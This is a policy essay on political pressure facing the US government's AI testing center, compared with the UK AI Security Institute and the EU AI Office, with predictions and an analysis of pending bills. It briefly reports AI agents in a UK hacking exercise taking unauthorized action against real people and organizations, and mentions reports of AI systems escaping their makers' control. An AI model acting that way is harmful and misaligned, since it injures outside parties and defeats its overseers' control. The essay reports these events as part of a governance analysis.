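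Two people familiar with the center's role told Transformer in July that it was still testing advanced models and doing research. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the center seems to have tested one of them days before that model went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But according to Transformer, the decision to impose controls came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, and the test results seem to have had little influence on it. This apparent lack of influence is a separate problem from silence. Gailmard and Patty's model suggests that experts lose their reason to build specialized skills when nobody uses their findings, even if they keep their jobs.

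Kratsios' support for more money is harder to reconcile with hostility. In July he told a House committee that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" and said its experts could easily earn more in private companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill on the center, told him that it would eventually need about $100 million a year.

Kratsios also stood to gain control of the center. Reuters relays a claim by a senior Commerce official that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it about six months before October, around April. If that is right, Cairncross already had a role in running the center, with Lutnick's consent, when he helped to order the halt. The episode would then look more like a new manager setting new rules than an attack by a rival. The claim comes from an anonymous official and passed through two news organizations,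 so it deserves only modest weight. A White House official gave The Information a similar explanation for moving staff, saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly.

Some people expect the center's closeness to the White House to bring it influence and money. This is possible, since the British institute has both and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Signs that the center is gaining them would include a permanent director, a larger budget, and officials citing its tests when they decide whether to restrict a model. As of early November, it had no permanent director, and critics worried that officials might soften its findings to please the AI industry.

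The record fits an effort to control the center better than an effort to destroy it. That counts as political hostility only if officials meant to weaken the center, and the evidence on their motives is mixed. Either way, public reporting on American models has suffered, because people outside government cannot see the tests and so cannot check them.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Some critics saw the change as a gesture toward the new administration in Washington.

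Ministers on both sides of the Atlantic had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names and narrowed their remits within about four months of each other. The international network followed and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It still has ten members, including the United States, and it met in Seoul this summer to complete its first guidance on good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Staw and colleagues would predict that a threatened organization becomes rigid and cuts its outside contacts, and the American center's continued membership is some evidence against this.

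The British institute kept publishing after its change of name, including about its own mistakes. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. Staff had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, giving the AI agents access to the open internet. In 10 of the runs, an agent had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute says it contained the problem within about an hour of discovery, and it published a technical report a week later (AISI's *Incident Report*). The quick disclosure suggests that fear of critics did not lead the institute to delay, but it may also have been the prudent choice, since some of the targets could have made the incident public themselves.

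Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the institute published technical guidance in October on gaps in how developers and testers evaluate models during training. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable also list several weaknesses the institute found, so the public learns something about leading American models from a British agency.

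Comparing the British and American institutes does not show that political pressure made the American one publish less, because they differ in too many other ways. The British institute has several times the money and more than three times the staff, so it would publish more under any government. British ministers also have less to lose from its findings, because most of the leading models it tests come from American companies. The American government has to weigh the interests of its own industry and of intelligence agencies that may want to keep a newly discovered weakness secret.

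The bodies also share research and testing under a formal agreement, so what one does can affect the other, and neither can be treated as an independent control. American officials may be content for the British to publish, or the British may publish more because the Americans have stopped.

Comparing the two bodies over time is slightly more informative than comparing them in a single year, because lasting differences such as size matter less. In late 2024 they published joint reports on American models. In July 2026 their joint report was on a Chinese model, and the safety documents for leading American models listed weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American center. The hostility could have caused this change on the American side, but by 2026 models had also become much more dangerous and the security agencies had begun to take an interest in them, both of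 which might have led even a friendly administration to keep more results secret.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 to apply the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Unlike the American and British bodies, it is a regulator that can demand documents, evaluate models and, under the act's original timetable, fine developers from August 2026. Much of the pressure on it has come from outside the EU. In April 2025 the US government objected to the office's draft code of practice, which tells developers how to comply with the law, and in July Meta refused to sign the final version. More than 40 European companies also asked for a two-year pause in the act's main duties. The Commission published the code in July 2025, about ten weeks late, and let the duties for general-purpose models begin that August as planned.

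The companies got more from the legislature. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission had proposed the delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late, so pressure from Washington does not fully explain it. This pressure also differs from political hostility by an agency's own superiors, because foreign governments and companies cannot dismiss the AI Office's staff or cut its budget. The office is known more for rules and guidance than for published tests of models, so no series of reports exists that could show whether it has become quieter.

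## What the evidence predicts for AI evaluation bodies

Most research on agencies under political attack covers bodies that could impose penalties, had a legal right to evidence, employed people who had few other places to work, and used methods that stayed useful for years. The American and British AI institutes have none of these features, so some of the findings apply to them much better than others.

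### How far the evidence carries over

Leaver's utility commissioners and the collectors at the Internal Revenue Service became cautious about decisions that hurt somebody. AI testers make no such decisions, so those findings are a poor guide to their behavior. Testers decide whether to publish a result and how firmly to word it. The closest comparisons are firearm research at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and medical guidelines at the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research. Neither agency could punish anyone, and when attacked, both kept the neutral part of their work and dropped the part that had made enemies. Because AI testers also lack enforcement power, silence is a safer prediction for them than leniency.

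The institutes also depend on companies for early access to models, and a company can withdraw it without giving a reason. This strengthens the prediction that the American center will drift toward testing Chinese models, because anyone can download many of them without a company's agreement. But testers under a friendly government would have the same incentive, so the drift is weaker evidence of political pressure than it would be at an agency that can demand documents. Voluntary access also makes complete silence less likely, because companies publish safety documents that credit outside testers. A finding can reach the public that way even if officials would prefer to withhold it.

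AI companies will pay testers far more than any government does. This strengthens the prediction that senior experts will leave early, but weakens the prediction that staff will become timid, since people with job offers have less to fear from dismissal. However, the companies whose models a tester examines may also be her next employers. The regulators in Hilton's original "minimal squawk" theory avoided provoking complaints from companies that might later hire them, so testers might go easy on American companies even without any politician's involvement.

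Test methods go out of date within months, which would make rigidity under threat especially damaging at an AI institute. In the joint British and American study of the Chinese model Kimi K3, the best American models already completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack. Slightly better models would finish it almost every time, so their scores would no longer show which was more capable. A new team rebuilding the institute would start with no current tests, but it would not need to rebuild decades of experience, because much of what testers knew two years earlier would no longer be useful.

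The center's record is also short. Officials at Brazil's environmental agencies were still resisting openly in the first year of Bolsonaro's presidency, but many had stopped by the third. The American center has faced hostility for about a year and a half at most, so its competent work in 2026 is only weak evidence about how it will behave in 2028.

### Five predictions

The first four predictions assume that officials above the center will keep deciding what it publishes and who runs it until the end of 2027. The fifth covers what happens after they stop. The percentages are rough judgments, not the output of a model.

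| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The center withholds unwelcome findings but does not publish false ones | 85% | Other testers find its published scores wrong, mostly in one direction |
| At least three quarters of its published assessments cover foreign models | 75% | Regular assessments devoted to leading American models |
| At least a quarter of the senior technical staff it had in June 2026 have left | 80% | Most of them stay |
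| In 2027 it publishes more documents on standards and methods than assessments | 55% | Assessments keep pace with major releases |
| After the pressure ends, it needs more than a year to report on American models as often as in late 2024 | 60% | Such reports resume within months |

An AI evaluation body under political pressure will probably withhold findings before it publishes false ones. An official can withhold a report with one instruction, but falsifying it takes the cooperation of the people who ran the test, any of whom could resign and talk. In early 2025, political appointees held back bird flu studies from the CDC's weekly journal and told the journal what to cover, according to CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal*. False scores for a Chinese model would also be risky because outsiders can download many of these models and test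 them.

Slanted findings are more likely than false ones. A center can choose the benchmarks on which American models do best, or emphasize its least favorable results for a Chinese model. Outsiders can't rerun the center's private software test. The best check is whether the center and the British institute rank the same models in the same order.

Counting assessments per quarter, the most obvious way to detect silence, would not have shown the change in 2026, because the center kept publishing at about the same rate. Counting only assessments of American models would not have shown it either, because those had already stopped.

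The number of weaknesses that companies credit the center with finding is a better sign, since officials in Washington don't write the companies' documents. Transformer found no such credits for the leading models it checked. The count is still imperfect, because a company may leave out classified or embarrassing findings. A researcher should therefore count credited weaknesses across several companies and compare the total with the British institute's.

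Both of the center's known assessments in late 2024 covered American models, and all three since June 2026 have covered Chinese ones. Three reports are too few to prove much, because a center that chose American and foreign models equally often would still pick three foreign models in a row one time in eight. Six in a row would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But the shift toward foreign models began before the halt, so even a long run would not show that the halt caused it.

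The British institute is a useful comparison because it also depends on voluntary access, loses staff to the same companies and must replace its tests just as often, but has not faced the same pressure from its own government. If both bodies stop producing findings about American models, the cause is probably the companies or the work itself. If only the American center stops, politics becomes a more likely explanation. If the center began testing Chinese models for propaganda again, that would count against the prediction.

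The center finished its assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2's release and published it nine days later. Researchers should track the two intervals separately because delays in each would suggest different problems. Longer testing would suggest that the center had lost staff, access or up-to-date tools. A longer wait for publication would suggest extra reviews or a superior who was slow to give permission. If testing took three weeks and clearance took three months, the center would still be technically competent, but its findings would arrive too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model.

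**Early loss of senior experts.** The center's director left over the summer, and so did Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, according to the LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Christiano had earlier led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend.

Popular Science's *Meet the former government officials who quit or retired* describes a study by the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, which found that long-serving staff with heavy responsibilities made up a disproportionate share of those leaving the Environmental Protection Agency. Some of those departures were ordinary retirements, but most AI researchers are too young for retirement to explain why they leave.

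The center has only about 30 employees, so its turnover rate will vary a lot by chance. At 6% a year, roughly the usual rate in the US government, it would lose about two people a year, and the chance of losing five or more would be about 3%. But AI researchers change jobs more often than most officials, so the British institute's turnover is a fairer baseline. Researchers should also record who left, because losing the two people who can design a test of AI models for biological weapons risks matters more than losing five others.

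The weakest of the predictions about the center under pressure is that it will do more standards work and less testing. Guidance on method offends nobody, needs no access to a company's model and suits a center inside a standards agency. But since June the center has published two guidance documents and three assessments, so guidance has not overtaken testing. Writing good guidance on how to measure how much a model helps an attacker also requires having tried it, so the new draft on this subject is partly evidence that the center still has its skills. Guidance that cites no recent tests by the center itself would be a better sign of trouble than more guidance alone.

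In the case histories, agencies resumed lost work most easily when nothing had replaced it. The American center's public reports have several possible substitutes, including the classified tests that the Treasury and security agencies are building, British reports on American models, and private auditors. Recovery could therefore be slow, since a future government might decide that it doesn't need the center to publish.

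Recovery could also be faster than in the older cases. The experts who leave will still be working on AI, and a friendly director with enough money could hire some of them back. If the June order is the only obstacle, reports could resume almost as soon as somebody cancels it. The 60% in the table therefore depends heavily on how many senior staff remain when the pressure ends.

### If critics attack laxity

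Critics who accuse an agency of doing too little can push it to do more, as they did at the embarrassed regional offices of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The American center may soon face criticism of this kind. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. The public is also worried. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to ABC News. His administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. If an AI agent causes serious damage and a committee asks why the center said nothing about the model beforehand, the center may publish several assessments of American models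 within a few months.

Such a surge would count against the predictions of silence and drift. It would not prove that the center had become independent, because its superiors would probably have approved the reports to protect themselves. The length of the surge and the quality of the new reports would help to explain it. If the surge ended after a quarter or two, as the Securities and Exchange Commission's did, the center was probably reacting to embarrassment. If the new reports rested on fewer tests or claimed more than their data supported, the pressure had made the center too eager to issue warnings, which also harms technical competence.

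A change in who controls the center would also weaken the predictions. Kim found that officials at the workplace safety agency had more discretion when elected institutions disagreed with one another. Until now the president's officials have restricted the center, while Congress has complained but passed no law. From January a hostile committee chair could question those officials under oath, so the center should say more publicly even if no bill passes. If it publishes nothing about American models through 2027 despite hearings, that would be better evidence of lasting damage than anything that happened in 2026.

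### What the proposed laws would protect

Members of Congress have written several bills that would put the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously approved one of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in June. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains the full terms. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), only as a discussion draft. The Senate's bill is S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

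| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing findings | The director may publish assessments | The director must publish periodic summaries of private audits, with redactions | Officials may release pooled, anonymous company data |
| Head of the center | The commerce secretary chooses; no fixed term | The commerce secretary chooses; no fixed term | No separate head |
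| Money authorized | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum for the center |
| Experts hired outside normal rules | At most 15 | No limit | Wider authority than now |
| Expiry of the center's legal basis | After five years | After three years | None |
| Location | Inside NIST, the standards agency | Commerce Department | Inside NIST |

None of the three contains a firm duty to publish the center's own assessments or a fixed term for its director, the two rules that would have done most to prevent the events of 2026.

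The difference between "may publish" and "must publish" matters in practice. When officials froze the CDC's outside communications in early 2025, an internal memo listed the kinds of work that could resume, including "regulatory or statutorily required communications", according to NPR's *Unease grows at the CDC as Trump administration keeps grip on research*. For everything else, the memo's advice was "if in doubt, err on the side of requesting approval". That advice would probably cover reports that the law allows but does not require.

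The AI Security and Innovation Act would require the director to assess American models as well as foreign ones. This improves on the center's present remit, but the bill sets no minimum number of assessments and no deadline. The director would also help define which models the bill covers. Peterson argues that officials who inherit a written procedure can learn exactly what satisfies it, and a hostile director could comply with this bill by assessing one minor American model a year.

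The bill also forbids the center to publish information that a company has provided unless the company agrees. This rule encourages companies to share information they would otherwise keep secret. But a cautious lawyer might decide that it covers the center's test results on a model the company lent it before release, in which case the company could veto the most important findings. A short clause stating that the center's own results are not company information would solve this.

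Other clauses in the AI Security and Innovation Act and the Great American AI Act would help more. Both bills would entitle the director to join any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The instruction to stay away from interagency meetings, which CNN's sources described, would have broken such a law. Both bills would also require a yearly report to Congress that covers staffing gaps, which would show outsiders whether the center was losing its experts. A freeze on communications would probably not stop these reports.

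The courts have not settled whether Congress could protect the director from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress can protect officials appointed by agency heads, and it left room to protect leaders of bodies with no executive power. A director chosen by the commerce secretary to run a center without regulatory powers fits both descriptions, so a fixed term under the AI Security and Innovation Act might survive a legal challenge. A fixed term would be harder to defend under the Great American AI Act, whose center would license private auditors and refer companies for prosecution.

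### Money and experts

An authorization sets how much Congress may spend but provides no money. The AI Security and Innovation Act's $20 million would double the center's funding if appropriators supplied all of it. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the cap on expert hiring, but withdrew both, Roll Call reports. According to Transformer, the $20 million ceiling came from a House rule that limits how much new bills can authorize.

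The Great American AI Act would also let the director charge fees to auditors and large AI developers, and spend them without waiting for Congress. That would protect the center from a hostile legislature, much as money from the Federal Reserve protected the consumer finance bureau. But the fees are optional (the director "may" charge them), so a hostile appointee could decline, as Russell Vought did when he asked the Federal Reserve for no new money. The developers paying the fees would also be the companies the center tests.

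The same problem affects hiring. Both House bills would let the commerce secretary appoint technical experts outside the usual hiring rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary. The center needs this to compete with AI companies. But the usual rules also make agencies hire on merit, the protection with the strongest evidence behind it. A secretary who wanted loyal staff could use the same power to hire them at high salaries. The cap of 15 appointments, about half the center's current staff, therefore limits how many loyalists the secretary could hire as well as how many experts. Requiring a panel of career scientists to approve each appointment would address the danger without a cap.

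S. 3952 has the most durable legal basis, because the center would not expire. The center's mission, however, would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. It could still assess models, using information that companies chose to provide, but only the company and the center could see anything the company called confidential. The bill would write into law much of the predicted shift from testing to standards.

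### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which replaced the part of their draft that covers advanced models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license private auditors. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and redacted audit reports, and the commerce secretary could suspend a dangerous model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one.

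The bill never mentions the center. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill creates the under secretary's post in a single line and provides neither funding nor special hiring powers, yet several major sets of rules are due within 180 days. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, unlike the department's other under secretaries. But King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, because licensed auditors can update their methods without a new law as models change.

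The bill's main strength as a protection is that publication doesn't depend on one office. If officials silenced the government's testers, companies would still have to release their audit reports or face fines of up to $1 million a day. Outside backup has already rescued climate research and disaster data, and the bill would make a version of it a legal requirement. The weak point is the licensing, because a hostile under secretary could license only undemanding auditors. The bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the auditors are independent of the AI industry, but the office would need to check their independence from the government too.

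### Moving the center out of NIST

Lawmakers have discussed separating the center from NIST or moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, according to Transformer. The case for a move is that the Commerce Department exists to promote business, which can conflict with finding faults in American products. Congress separated accident investigators from the Transportation Department in 1975 for a similar reason. But the Great American AI Act would take the center out of NIST and keep it in the Commerce Department, which would leave the conflict in place. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only permit the secretary to study a move.

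NIST also offers some protection. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the center's publications would follow the review procedures of NIST's laboratories, which are scientific and predate the dispute over AI. A separate center of 30 people would have to find its own lawyers, accountants and computer security staff, a burden that the Chemical Safety Board has struggled with.

A move would not have prevented the halt, because the White House ordered it. Reuters relayed a plan to move three of the center's senior officials there, which would bring the center closer to the people who gave that order. Three people are about a tenth of the staff and probably a much larger share of its leadership. A duty to publish would protect the center better than a move, and it would apply wherever those officials work.

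### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law by early December. By September 17, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in February, and the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The Great American AI Act stalled partly because it would override many state AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling that a "non-starter", and most Democrats also thought it went too far.

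Any bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The new majorities make a stronger version more likely. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says that strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. A president is unlikely to sign a law whose main purpose is to stop his own officials from silencing an agency, unless it is part of a larger bill he wants.

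Spending laws are therefore the most realistic route in 2027. Congress could give the center more money on condition that it publish a summary of every assessment, or tell the committees in writing why it withheld one. Trump could reject this only by vetoing other agencies' funding too. Spending laws have already kept the Chemical Safety Board open and restarted the CDC's research on gun violence. Their conditions usually last only a year, so Congress would have to keep renewing them.
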